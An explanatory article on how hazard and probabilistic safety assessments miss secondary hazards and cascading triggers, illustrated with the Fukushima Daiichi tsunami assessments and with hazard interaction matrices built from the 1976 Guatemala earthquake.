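# Finding the Secondary Hazards and Triggers That Safety Assessments Leave Out

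## What secondary triggers are and how assessments come to omit them

A safety assessment is an attempt to work out what could go wrong with a place or a system, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Cities make them for earthquakes and floods, and operators make them for nuclear plants and chemical works. Each one relies on a hazard model, a description of the harmful events that the assessors consider, with their causes and probabilities. Every model leaves out some events. Many of these omissions don't matter because the missing event is too rare or too mild. The serious omissions often involve an event that something else sets off, which assessors easily miss when they study hazards one at a time.

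### Hazards, triggers and cascades

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a broad definition of *hazard* in 2017. It takes in any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt social and economic life or degrade the environment. A reference list of some 280 hazards, UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), builds on that definition. (UNDRR is the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.)

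When a heavy storm hits a town in a valley, rain may soak a slope above the river until it gives way. The landslide dams the river, and water backs up into the streets. The storm is the primary hazard, the event from which the assessment starts. The landslide and the flood are secondary hazards, because an earlier hazard set each of them off. A trigger is the event or condition that sets off a hazard, so the landslide is both a secondary hazard of the storm and the trigger of the flood. The whole sequence is a cascade. Gill and Malamud (2016) describe a similar storm in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, where the flood can also erode the foot of other slopes and cause more landslides, which can in turn cause more flooding.

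"Secondary" refers only to order. The later hazard may do far more harm than the first, as the 2011 tsunami did at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.

Writers disagree about how much the word "cascade" should imply. Disaster Risk Gateway's online glossary entry *(Cascading) Hazard* defines it as just an initial hazard followed by a chain of related hazards. Pescaroli and Alexander, as summarised in Bahmani's *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, reserve "cascading disaster" for extreme events whose secondary crises can match or exceed the original one. The wider sense, a chain in which each hazard or failure sets off or helps to set off the next, is more useful to an assessor because nobody knows beforehand how large the last event in the chain will be.

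### Missing consequences and missing routes

Omitting a secondary trigger can leave two kinds of gap in a hazard model. One is a missing consequence. For example, a city's model may include earthquakes and the building collapses they cause, but not the fires that can start when a strong earthquake breaks gas pipes and brings down power lines. An assessor can find this gap by working forward from the earthquake and asking what else it could cause.

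The other gap is a missing route to a hazard. A coastal town's model may include only tsunamis caused by earthquakes, though undersea landslides and volcanic eruptions can cause them too. To find the missing routes, the assessor has to work backward from the tsunami to everything that could produce it. This gap is probably the harder of the two to notice, because the hazard is already on the list and seems covered.

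The UN profiles show how easily the separate routes can be overlooked. The original edition had four tsunami profiles, one for each kind of cause. UNDRR and the International Science Council merged them in 2025, reasoning that a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts for the user whatever caused it. That is reasonable for planning a beach evacuation, but anyone estimating tsunami frequency from its causes has to keep the routes separate, because each adds to the total. Suppose that earthquakes send a damaging wave ashore twice in 1,000 years on average and undersea landslides do so once. A model that includes only earthquakes then understates the frequency by a third. It may also lead a town to buy a warning system that responds only to strong shaking.

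A long historical record can sometimes account for triggered hazards without any modelling of triggers. Gill and Malamud report an argument by Marzocchi and colleagues (2012) that a catalogue of past tsunamis already includes the triggered ones, so an assessor who wants the hazard over the next fifty years can take the frequency directly from it. This works only where the record is long enough, and a local database may contain only a few events or none. The long-run frequency is also little help in the hours after an earthquake, when the probability of a tsunami is far above average.

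### Four relations between two hazards

Two hazards that occur close together may stand in any of four relations.

The simplest relation between two hazards is triggering, in which one causes the other. In a weaker relation, one hazard makes the other more likely without setting it off. Gill and Malamud describe the two as ends of a continuum, separated by a threshold. For example, a trigger pushes a slope past the point of failure, while a hazard that only raises the probability moves the slope closer to that point. The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Nepal in April 2015 did both. It triggered thousands of landslides, at least 69 of which dammed rivers, and it weakened other slopes so that later monsoon rain was more likely to bring them down. An assessor who looked only at the days after the earthquake would have found the triggered landslides but missed the lasting damage to other slopes.

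Two hazards may also have a common cause. One storm can cause both a flood and a landslide, without either causing the other. Machinery can fail the same way, as when a burst pipe floods two backup pumps in the same basement.

Lastly, two hazards may coincide by chance, and their effects can still interact. The volcano Pacaya in Guatemala erupted on 27 May 2010, and Tropical Storm Agatha reached the country two days later. Ash from the eruption had blocked Guatemala City's already inadequate drains, which made the storm's flooding worse. An assessor therefore cannot simply add up the harm each hazard would do alone.

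Other conditions can strengthen or weaken any of these links. Gill and Malamud's example is urban growth, which makes a storm more likely to cause a flood. One hazard can also make another less likely, as when heavy rain suppresses fires that would have followed a building's collapse.

To put numbers on a relation, assessors use conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The notation P(B | A) means "the probability of B, given A". Suppose that a severe storm strikes the valley in 10 years out of 100, and that a landslide blocks the river in 5 years out of 100. The probability that both happen in the same year depends on how the landslides fall:

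- If storms have no bearing on landslides: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or once in 200 years.
- If a landslide occurs in 40% of storm years: 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or once in 25 years.

Storms and landslides are equally frequent in both lines, but P(landslide | storm) differs. An assessor who wrongly assumed the two were independent would understate the probability of both occurring by a factor of eight.

If A triggers B or raises its probability, P(B | A) is higher than the ordinary probability of B. The same is usually true if A and B share a cause, but preventing A would then do nothing to prevent B, because the shared cause would still be there. If A and B coincide only by chance, P(B | A) equals the ordinary probability of B.

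Published hazard lists cover the four relations unevenly. The original UN list of 302 hazards excluded compound and cascading hazards. The 2025 profiles add a diagram of what can trigger each hazard and what it can trigger. The profiles mention amplifying relations where information is available, but the diagrams do not capture unrelated hazards that strike together. UNDRR and the International Science Council call the diagrams a first step and a great simplification. They also warn that the list of triggers is not exhaustive, so a link's absence from a diagram is weak evidence that it does not exist.

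### What a probabilistic safety assessment calculates

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) uses a hazard model to calculate how often accidents occur. Americans usually call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) treats the two names as equivalent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outlines the steps in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each system that has to respond, with one branch for success and another for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in safe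 recovery or in damage. A fault tree breaks the failure of one of these systems down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it, such as a pump and a valve failing together. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures along a path gives the frequency of that sequence. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, as described in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.

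Each probability along a path must be conditional on the events before it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main cooling system fails in 1 case out of 100, and the backup has the same failure rate. If the two systems fail independently, the break leads to damage once in 10 million years. If whatever disables the main system also disables the backup one time in ten, the figure is once in a million years. The tree has the same shape in both cases, so a reader could not tell from the drawing alone which assumption the analysts had made.

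PSA has often revealed things that engineers had overlooked. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the earliest comprehensive PSA of nuclear plants, found that a break in a small pipe could contribute more to overall risk than the large break that plants had to be designed to withstand, contrary to what most experts thought at the time. The study also drew attention to single causes that disable several redundant parts at once.

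Still, a tree contains only the branches that analysts drew. Siu and colleagues say that no practical method of engineering analysis can guarantee that analysts have identified every important scenario. They add that a scenario's absence from a PSA does not mean that the analysts thought it impossible. The analysts may have judged it unimportant for the decision at hand, or nobody may have known about it at the time, and the total frequency looks the same in either case.

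### Five points at which a trigger drops out

Nuclear analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from what a model leaves out. Under NRC guidance on uncertainty in PSA, this includes screening and simplifying assumptions as well as events that nobody has thought of. To find omissions, an assessor needs to divide them further, by the stage of the assessment at which the trigger was left out.

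1. Nobody listed it. The idea never arose, or the assessors borrowed a standard list that lacked it. A port authority might consider earthquakes and storms and never think of a landslide on the seabed.

2. The assessors screened it out on its own. Screening means dropping hazards from further analysis by stated criteria, usually because they are rare or do little harm. A hazard can meet those criteria alone and still set off or worsen another: a thin fall of ash that damages no roofs can block the drains that a town will need in the next storm.

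3. The assessors kept it but treated it as independent. Each hazard is then in the model with a sound probability of its own, and the error lies in the combination. A city's fire plan may count on full water pressure, although the earthquake that starts the fires also breaks the mains.

4. It lay outside the system boundary. Every assessment stops somewhere, at a fence, at the edge of a map or at the limit of an agency's powers. A hospital may examine its own generators with care and never look at the road by which their fuel arrives.

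5. The assessors knew about it and set it aside. Draft guidance from the NRC acknowledges one reason for this, namely factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for treating. The engineers at a plant may know that wildfire smoke could keep the relief shift at home, and leave it out because they cannot agree on a number.

It is unclear how common each of these is. UNDRR and the International Science Council state that many hazard and risk assessments still treat hazards as independent, but they give no count. Gill and Malamud also call the single-hazard approach commonplace and warn that it can lead planners to underestimate risk or make decisions that leave people more exposed to the ignored hazards.

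Bahmani, in a preprint of July 2026, reviewed 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025. In 18 of them, more than for any other kind of secondary hazard, the initial hazard led mainly to a failure of technology or infrastructure. Bahmani also cites Mühlhofer and colleagues (2024), who attributed between 64% and 89% of service disruptions to failures spreading from one system to another, often beyond the area the hazard struck. An assessment that ends at the edge of the flooded or shaken area would miss much of that disruption. The 43 cases need some care because a single reviewer screened the studies. They also include only events with at least a moderate cascade, so they show where these cascades went but not how often a hazard starts one. The more complex cascades averaged 7.6 steps and the moderate ones 6.5, a difference too small to rule out chance, so an assessor cannot safely set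 the boundary by stopping after the first few steps.

The five points call for different remedies. A longer brainstorming session may find a trigger that nobody listed, as may an interaction matrix, which pairs every hazard with every other. Neither will help with a trigger that the assessors already know about and have set aside, because someone with the authority to reopen the question has to decide to do so.

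## How the tsunami assessment for Fukushima Daiichi went wrong

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid and sent a tsunami over the site. The water disabled nearly all of the backup power, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated the tsunami hazard several times since the 1960s. A 2008 calculation gave a water height of up to 15.7 m at the site, whose main level was 10 m. The volume on safety assessment in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a study by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), records what TEPCO calculated and what it did with the results.

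### The calculations from 1966 to 2009

The ground at the site originally lay 30 to 35 m above the local port datum, a reference level about 0.7 m below mean sea level. TEPCO dug it down to 10 m for Units 1 to 4 and 13 m for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 m. A low site made it cheaper to pump cooling water up from the sea, and TEPCO saw no sign in the recent historical record that a flood would reach it.

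The estimates of tsunami height, in metres above the same datum, were these:

| Year | Basis | Height |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Japanese civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 and about 5 |
| 2008 | Trial: earthquake on the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 elsewhere on the site |
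| 2008–09 | Trial: repeat of the earthquake of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | Standard method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 at the shore, 15.5 on the site |

The 1966 figure of 3.122 m came from a single tsunami, which a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile had sent across the Pacific in 1960. TEPCO used the level that the tide gauge recorded at Onahama Port, 50 km south of the plant. Common practice in other countries was to assume an earthquake larger than any on record, at the nearest possible point to the site, because a short record may not contain the worst case. TEPCO added no such margin, and 3.122 m was still the plant's licensed design height in March 2011.

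In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants. The assessor starts with a fixed list of earthquake sources, varies the position, depth and angle of each fault, simulates the tsunami from every version, and designs for the highest and lowest water levels. TEPCO ran 145 simulations. The highest water came from a source modelled on a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, whose magnitude TEPCO rounded up from 7.9 to 8. TEPCO then raised the seawater pumps, and made a similar change after the 2009 update.

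The weakness was the list of tsunami sources. An assessor could vary the details of each source but could not add a new one. The list included the 1938 earthquake but had no source on the stretch of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, that faces the plant. The civil engineers built the list from historical tsunamis, and historical records had no large earthquake on that stretch.

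The absence of a very large earthquake from the record was weak evidence of safety. TEPCO's list of damaging earthquakes near the site began in 1611, so it covered about 400 years. An earthquake that occurs on average once in 1,000 years has about a 67% chance (0.999^400) of not appearing in a record that long. Nuclear assessors usually want to cover events as rare as once in 10,000 years.

TEPCO also ran what it called trial calculations, which went beyond the standard method. In the first, in 2006, it tested a prototype method for estimating probabilities and got a frequency for a tsunami above 10 m of between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. TEPCO presented the result at a conference but did not regard it as the real frequency at the plant.

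The 2008 trial calculation followed a proposal by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government-funded body, that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. The proposal included no wave model, so TEPCO used one from an 1896 earthquake that struck more than 100 km to the north and caused a 38 m tsunami. In effect, TEPCO moved a known earthquake along the fault to the part nearest the plant, much as international practice had long recommended. The 15.7 m result was for the southern end of the site, where the ground stood at 10 m.

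The other trial used the earthquake of 869, which researchers knew partly from layers of soil that its tsunami had left on land. A 2001 study had estimated that such tsunamis occurred every 800 to 1,100 years, and more than 1,100 years had passed since 869. TEPCO modelled a magnitude 8.4 earthquake and found that the water would reach 8.7 m. This was below the main site level but 2.6 m above the highest level for which TEPCO had prepared the seawater pumps, which carried away the reactors' heat and cooled most of the emergency diesel generators.

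### Why TEPCO did not act on the trials

TEPCO gave five reasons for not protecting the plant against the higher figures:

- There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- The standard method had the agreement of all the Japanese institutions involved, and other utilities used it.
- The Central Disaster Management Council, a government body, and the two prefectures did not include a source off the plant either.
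- Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible in the trench.
- The 869 earthquake needed more research before anyone applied it to nuclear sites.

The first three reasons are nearly the same. The council had rejected a trench source because it was unclear whether anyone could assume an earthquake where none had occurred before, and the standard method left it out on similar grounds. Both relied on the historical record, so their agreement added little to it. The fourth reason is irrelevant because the 15.7 m result required an earthquake of only about magnitude 8.

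TEPCO drilled five boreholes along the coast to look for deposits from the tsunami of 869. It found some in the two north of the plant but none in the three to the south. This did not fully fit the model TEPCO had used, which was a good reason to keep investigating. In 2009 the utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the list of tsunami sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO formed a working group on protective measures. But TEPCO put no interim protection in place during this work, and the IAEA criticises it for this.

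The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) is more critical. It faults TEPCO for paying too little attention to evidence of large tsunamis about every thousand years, and for not reporting the 2008 simulations to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. It also faults the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, for neither commissioning nor reviewing studies of how far a tsunami would run up the site. According to the IAEA, the regulator did not expect to receive a tsunami evaluation under the safety review then under way until as late as 2016.

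The two accounts differ on which earthquake TEPCO simulated in 2008. The Carnegie Endowment says it was a repeat of the 869 earthquake and argues that TEPCO should have followed up at once because that event had really happened. The IAEA attributes the 15.7 m result to the hypothetical trench source. The IAEA's later account is probably right, because it draws on meetings with TEPCO and gives the results of the two simulations separately. If so, Carnegie's argument is weaker for the reactor buildings, because the tsunami from a repeat of 869 did not reach them in TEPCO's model. The argument still holds for the pumps.

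A modest precaution helped at Tokai-2, another company's plant farther south on the same coast. In 2002, its operator had estimated a tsunami of 4.88 m. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a more severe scenario in 2007, the operator decided to build a higher wall around the plant's seawater pumps. By the time the 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 m there, workers had sealed the pipe openings into one pump pit but not the other. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled one of the three diesel generators, while the other two kept their cooling. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without the work.

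### What wave height left out

The standard method produced a water level, and TEPCO worked mainly to protect the plant against water at that level. The most serious omission was the state of the plant when the water arrived.

Seven transmission lines connected Fukushima Daiichi to the grid. Six led to the same substation, and some pylons carried as many as four lines. One line was out of service for maintenance, and the earthquake cut off the rest. All twelve available diesel generators then started as designed. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes after the earthquake and left only one of them working. Two of the others were above the basement and stayed dry, but were useless because their switchboards were in the basement. The water also cut off battery power to Units 1, 2 and 4, so the operators there lost their instruments.

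The earthquake was a common cause of both power losses, because it cut off grid power and triggered the flood that disabled the generators. Treating the two losses as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of losing both.

Debris was a smaller omission. The civil engineers' method treated water level as most important and left debris and the force of the waves for later work. Floating wreckage damaged the seawater pumps in 2011, but the pumps remained standing, and the water that covered their motors would have stopped them anyway.

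The earthquake also lowered the land by about 0.66 m, from 10 m to 9.34 m at the main site. A flood that reached 12 m would then be nearly 2.7 m deep there instead of 2 m. TEPCO's simulations allowed for this movement, but an assessor who subtracts a surveyed ground level from a predicted wave height could easily miss it.

Finally, the waves reinforced one another. The rupture was so long that different parts of it sent out separate trains of waves, and some of these reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together. At the Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 km to the south, they arrived further apart, and the tsunami was 9.1 m high at the shore, compared with 13.1 m at Daiichi. The IAEA says nobody had realised this could happen. The Carnegie Endowment says the effect was well understood and modellers had predicted it, but it describes waves reflecting off the land, so the two organisations may be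 referring to different effects.

### What the plant's PSA covered

In November 2010 TEPCO completed a periodic safety review of Unit 1. The review's probabilistic safety assessment estimated a core damage frequency of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about once in 26 million years. The IAEA notes that TEPCO's figures for the plant were at least a hundred times lower than the average for similar reactors worldwide, and that nobody investigated the difference.

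The PSA covered only "internal events", meaning accidents that begin with a failure in the plant's own systems, such as a broken pipe. It left out fires and floods inside the buildings, earthquakes, tsunamis, accidents in the spent fuel pools, and accidents at more than one reactor. Japanese rules did not require the PSA to cover any of these. The regulator had told operators in 2006 to carry out seismic PSAs, but TEPCO had not finished the one for this plant.

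The PSA included a total loss of alternating-current power, which contributed 6% of the result. The contribution was small partly because the analysts assumed a 95% chance that grid power would return within 30 minutes, and partly because a reactor could borrow power from its neighbour. In 2011 grid power took more than nine days to return, according to *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), a review by NRC staff. The 95% figure may have been reasonable for an ordinary grid fault, but the analysts needed the probability of recovery after an earthquake strong enough to bring down pylons. Such an earthquake was likely to leave the neighbouring reactor in trouble too.

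The lower figure in TEPCO's own prototype estimate, one in a million a year for a tsunami above 10 m, is about 25 times the total core damage frequency that TEPCO reported for Unit 1. The higher figure is about 250 times the reported frequency. Not every such tsunami would necessarily melt the fuel, but the IAEA considers that core damage was likely once water reached the electrical rooms. Both figures are below the IAEA's target for existing plants, which is one case of core damage in 10,000 years, so they would not by themselves have shown the plant to be unacceptable. They would have shown that TEPCO's PSA omitted what was probably the largest risk. The IAEA argues that a basic tsunami PSA would have given a core damage frequency above the target.

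A leak inside the building in 1991 had also given warning of the flood risk. Seawater escaped from a corroded pipe in the basement of Unit 1 at 20 cubic metres an hour and entered a diesel generator room through the door and cable openings. The IAEA infers that analysts should have expected the basement's electrical equipment to flood at least once in 1,000 reactor-years, though this is a rough estimate from one leak. Still, an assessor who started with a flooded basement and worked backward to its possible causes would have identified flooding from the sea as well as from a leaking pipe.

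TEPCO said it had not done a probabilistic safety assessment for tsunamis because the uncertainties were large and there was no established method. It could still have made a rough estimate with a wide range.

### Onagawa and the trouble with thresholds

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, began with an even lower tsunami estimate. Its owner, Tohoku Electric Power, searched the historical literature in 1970 and estimated 2 to 3 m. Later calculations raised this to 9.1 m and then to 13.6 m, and in 2011 the tsunami reached 13.8 m. The first estimate was more than 10 m too low, but the main site stood at 14.8 m, which was still high enough.

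Even so, part of the plant flooded. Siu and colleagues report that the water surged past a barrier without rising above the site, and that the flooding and the loss of several power lines complicated the shutdown. An assessor who checked only whether the wave would exceed 14.8 m would have correctly concluded that it would not, but would have missed this flooding.

Engineers call a level beyond which damage suddenly gets much worse a "cliff edge". The IAEA applies the term to tsunamis, and the 2011 accident gives some support for this. Ground acceleration exceeded the revised design values at three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors without seriously affecting safety, whereas water in the basements disabled the power supply all at once. Siu and colleagues object to taking the term too literally, because doing so draws effort towards extreme floods, whose frequency is hardest to estimate, and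 away from lesser floods that coincide with another failure. Inspections at US plants after the accident found poor seals and overlooked water paths that could create significant risk well below the design flood level. The damage a flood does also depends on more than its height. At the French plant Cruas 4 in 2009, vegetation carried by floodwater cut off the service water.

A simple example shows how a threshold can mislead. Suppose that floods above the site level occur once in 10,000 years and always cause core damage. Floods that stay a few metres lower occur once in 500 years and cause damage 10% of the time, through a bad seal or a failed pump. The contributions are:

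- Above the site level: 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001 a year.
- Below it: 1/500 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year.

A model with a single threshold would count the lower floods as harmless, though they account for two-thirds of the risk. It would also exaggerate the value of a higher wall compared with seals, warnings and repairs. Siu and colleagues recommend hazard curves, which give the frequency of floods at every level, so that analysts can estimate the damage at each level.

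Siu and colleagues also warn against screening out hazards too early. Before 2011, many PSA analysts concentrated on internal events and generally discounted external floods, despite cases such as the 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France. They were also tempted to dismiss accidents at plants of other designs or in other countries. Siu and colleagues want analysts to search systematically for ways a plant can fail, so that they don't drop a hazard merely because they expect it to be unimportant. The team admits that fully analyzing hazards that occur together was still beyond normal PSA practice in 2016, though simple worst-case calculations were available.

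### What was knowable in 2010

Some of the case against TEPCO depends on hindsight. The prevailing view among Japanese scientists was that the trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, and nobody could have known how the wave trains would combine. The 2008 trial calculation was also less accurate than the close match between its 15.7 m result and the 15.5 m flood suggests. It gave at most 9.3 m in front of Units 1 to 4, where the real tsunami was about 13 m, and it assumed a much smaller earthquake. The Carnegie Endowment says only that better practice "might" have led TEPCO to predict the scale of the disaster, and accepts that warning signs are easier to spot afterwards.

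TEPCO also had the trial results, and it knew that the generators and switchboards were in basements and that the power lines shared pylons. In the 1960s, earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska had shown that other Pacific trenches could produce earthquakes this large. The IAEA argues that this was enough to assume a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan. TEPCO had used the Chilean earthquake as the source of a distant tsunami, but not as evidence that a similar earthquake could happen nearby.

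It could also have given the disputed earthquake a probability without waiting for scientists to agree. Suppose an assessor in 2010 thought there was a one in ten chance that the trench off Fukushima could produce such an earthquake, and that if it could, it would do so once in 1,000 years. The expected frequency is then 1/10 × 1/1,000 per year, or once in 10,000 years. That alone equals the IAEA's target for core damage from all causes. Siu and colleagues favour an approach like this, in which the estimate reflects the range of informed opinion, not just the most popular view.

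The failures fall at all five of the points where an assessment can lose a trigger:

1. Nobody listed it. On the IAEA's account, this is true of the separate wave trains from one long rupture.
2. The assessors screened it out on its own. TEPCO's earthquake assessment set aside magnitude 8 earthquakes on the trench because they were too far away to shake the plant badly, although earthquakes there are the ones that cause tsunamis. The civil engineers set aside debris in a similar way.
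3. They treated it as independent. The PSA's analysts counted on the grid returning and on help from the next reactor, as if whatever disabled one supply would spare the others.
4. It lay outside the boundary. The PSA dealt with internal events at one reactor, which excluded the sea and the five other reactors.
5. They knew about it and set it aside. The trench earthquake, the repeat of 869 and the tsunami PSA all belong here.

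The problem with the trench earthquake moved from the first point to the fifth. TEPCO's 1966 assessment included no such source, and a wider search might have found one. By 2008 TEPCO had modelled the earthquake and estimated the flood height. More searching was unlikely to help by then, because TEPCO had no rule for what to do about a serious result while experts still disagreed over it.

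## Listing the hazards and asking which can set off which

An interaction matrix is a table with possible triggers in its rows and possible results in its columns. Each cell records whether the trigger can cause the result. Filling in the table makes an assessor examine pairs of hazards that nobody would otherwise have considered together. It might have exposed the shared threat to the plant's power supplies, though it would not have settled TEPCO's doubts about the trench earthquake. The earthquake row would have had marks under loss of grid power and tsunami, and the tsunami row would have had one under loss of backup power.

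Reading along a row of the table helps to find missing consequences of a hazard, and reading down a column, such as the one for tsunamis, helps to find missing ways a hazard could be set off.

### Choosing the list

Most assessors start from a published list. *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (Gill and Malamud, 2014) uses a list of 21 natural hazards, from earthquakes and floods to wildfires and geomagnetic storms. Nuclear assessors have a longer list, which the European project ASAMPSA_E (Advanced Safety Assessment: Extended PSA) drew up after the Fukushima accident. *Hazards and hazard combinations relevant for the safety of nuclear power plants* (Decker, Brinkman and Raimond, 2017) describes the list's 73 natural hazards and 24 man-made hazards that originate outside the plant, such as pipeline and military accidents. More than 100 experts from 31 organisations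 worked on the project's reports, according to the *Final Report Summary* from the European Union's research information service, CORDIS.

Decker and colleagues regard the list as comprehensive because it includes every type of hazard that the IAEA, the Western European nuclear regulators and others had cited. Using it keeps an assessor from forgetting a known hazard but doesn't help find one that nobody has cited.

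A general list also has to fit the place. In *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala*, Gill, Malamud and colleagues (2020) began with the same 21 hazards and dropped snowstorms and snow avalanches. They split the remaining 19 into 37 subtypes, 33 of which can occur in Guatemala's southern highlands.

Splitting a hazard into types can change which hazards an assessment includes. Guatemala's highlands have no sea coast, so an assessor with a single entry for "tsunami" would probably cross it off. But the highlands have lakes, and Gill and colleagues listed marine and freshwater tsunamis separately. In 2005, Hurricane Stan triggered a debris flow beside Lake Atitlán, which caused a tsunami in the lake and a small flood on the shore.

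More detail also means more work, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of hazards. A list of 21 hazards gives 441 cells, a list of 33 gives 1,089, and ASAMPSA_E's list of 97 would give 9,409.

The list should include some hazards from beyond the site. In *How to Introduce Hazards in Level 1 PSA*, Kumar, Raimond and colleagues (2016) want nuclear assessors to include hazards that may never reach the plant but could damage nearby infrastructure, especially the high-voltage switchyard, or threaten a neighbouring installation. Assessors are then less likely to miss a trigger because it lies outside the system boundary.

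The rows can also hold triggers that are not themselves hazards. Gill and Malamud (2017), in *Hazard Interrelationship Matrix (Anthropogenic Processes)*, put 18 kinds of human activity against the 21 natural hazards. Gill's doctoral thesis, *Increasing the Understanding and Characterisation of Natural Hazard Interactions* (2016), which includes this work, lists 57 examples of such activities triggering a natural hazard, 52 of them with case studies. In Guatemala, people interviewed for the later study named road building and deforestation as triggers of landslides, and groundwater pumping as a trigger of subsidence. The 18 activities are all intentional and non-malicious, so an assessor worried about sabotage would have to add rows. The same format works for software faults or the actions of AI agents.

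### A matrix of four hazards

The small matrix below draws on evidence from the magnitude 7.5 earthquake in Guatemala in 1976. "Recorded" marks a link that occurred in 1976, as summarised by Gill and colleagues. "Plausible" marks a link that makes physical sense but has no example here from that earthquake. "Dam" includes built dams and natural dams formed when a landslide blocks a river.

| Trigger | Earthquake | Landslide | Dam failure | Flood |
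| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake | Recorded: aftershocks | Recorded: over 10,000 landslides, rockfalls and debris flows | Plausible: shaking cracks a dam | Plausible: the ground sinks towards the water level |
| Landslide | No known route | Plausible: debris overloads a lower slope | Recorded: a river breaks through the debris blocking it | Recorded: water backs up behind the debris |
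| Dam failure | No known route | Plausible: the surge undercuts a slope | Plausible: the surge overtops a dam downstream | Recorded: the released water floods land below |
| Flood | No known route | Plausible: the river erodes the foot of a slope | Plausible: water flows over the top | Counted as one flood |

To find a chain, the assessor starts in the earthquake row and picks a marked cell, such as landslide. The assessor then goes to the landslide row and picks a marked cell there, such as dam failure, and then goes to the dam failure row and picks flood. This gives a chain of three steps, all of which happened in 1976: earthquake to landslide, landslide to dam failure, and dam failure to flood.

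A shorter chain, from earthquake to landslide to flood, leads to a different kind of flood. Water backs up gradually behind a blockage and floods the land upstream, whereas a breach sends water downstream all at once. The two floods threaten different people and allow different amounts of warning, so an assessor should note the difference in the cells or split "flood" into two entries.

When an earthquake causes a flood, it usually does so through subsidence, which is not one of the four hazards. If the assessor records only direct links, the matrix will leave this route out. Adding subsidence as a fifth hazard is the better solution, but a note in the earthquake-to-flood cell will at least record the route.

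Writing "no known route" in a cell is also better than leaving it empty, because someone who reviews the matrix years later cannot tell whether an empty cell means that the assessors ruled out the link or never considered it.

A chain from the matrix is only a candidate for further study. Each link may need conditions that the previous one does not provide. For example, a small landslide will not block a large river, and a blocked river may flow around the debris. The number of chains also grows quickly with their length. If every hazard could set off three others, a single starting hazard would lead to 27 chains of three steps. Some chains loop back to an earlier hazard.

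### Why the two directions need separate cells

An earthquake can trigger a landslide, but a landslide has no known way to trigger a damaging earthquake. The matrix therefore needs one cell for A triggering B and another for B triggering A. Conditional probabilities alone can hide the difference. Suppose that records for a valley cover 1,000 months, with a strong earthquake in 10 of them, a large landslide in 20, and both in 8:

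- P(landslide | earthquake) = 8/10 = 80%, compared with 2% in an ordinary month.
- P(earthquake | landslide) = 8/20 = 40%, compared with 1% in an ordinary month.

Each event is 40 times more probable in months when the other occurs. The increase is always the same in both directions, because both ratios compare the number of months with both events to the number expected by chance. A landslide is good evidence that an earthquake has happened, but it did not cause the earthquake, and stabilising the slopes would not prevent earthquakes. To fill in the two cells correctly, the assessor needs to know which event came first or how one could produce the other.

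In *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Taekema and Brinkman (2019) explicitly considered the order of hazards at the High Flux Reactor in Petten, in the Netherlands. They examined all 64 ordered pairs of eight hazards, including each hazard followed by itself. They used engineering judgement or published guides such as ASAMPSA_E's to decide whether one hazard could conceivably cause, result in or coincide with the other, and marked 26 pairs as wholly or partly dependent. Strong wind followed by flooding inside the building is one of them, but the reverse is not, because water in a building cannot affect the weather. Pairing a hazard with itself was also useful because, for example, a fire can bring down the wall to the next room and start a second fire there.

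ASAMPSA_E's chart distinguishes causal links, which run in one direction, from links between hazards that share a cause. For example, a cold front may bring high wind, lightning, heavy rain and hail. Hail does not cause lightning, so a matrix limited to causal links would leave the cell for that pair empty, and an assessor might wrongly treat the two as independent. Decker and colleagues point out that the common cause need not be a hazard itself. A cause that isn't a hazard may have no row in the matrix unless the assessor adds one.

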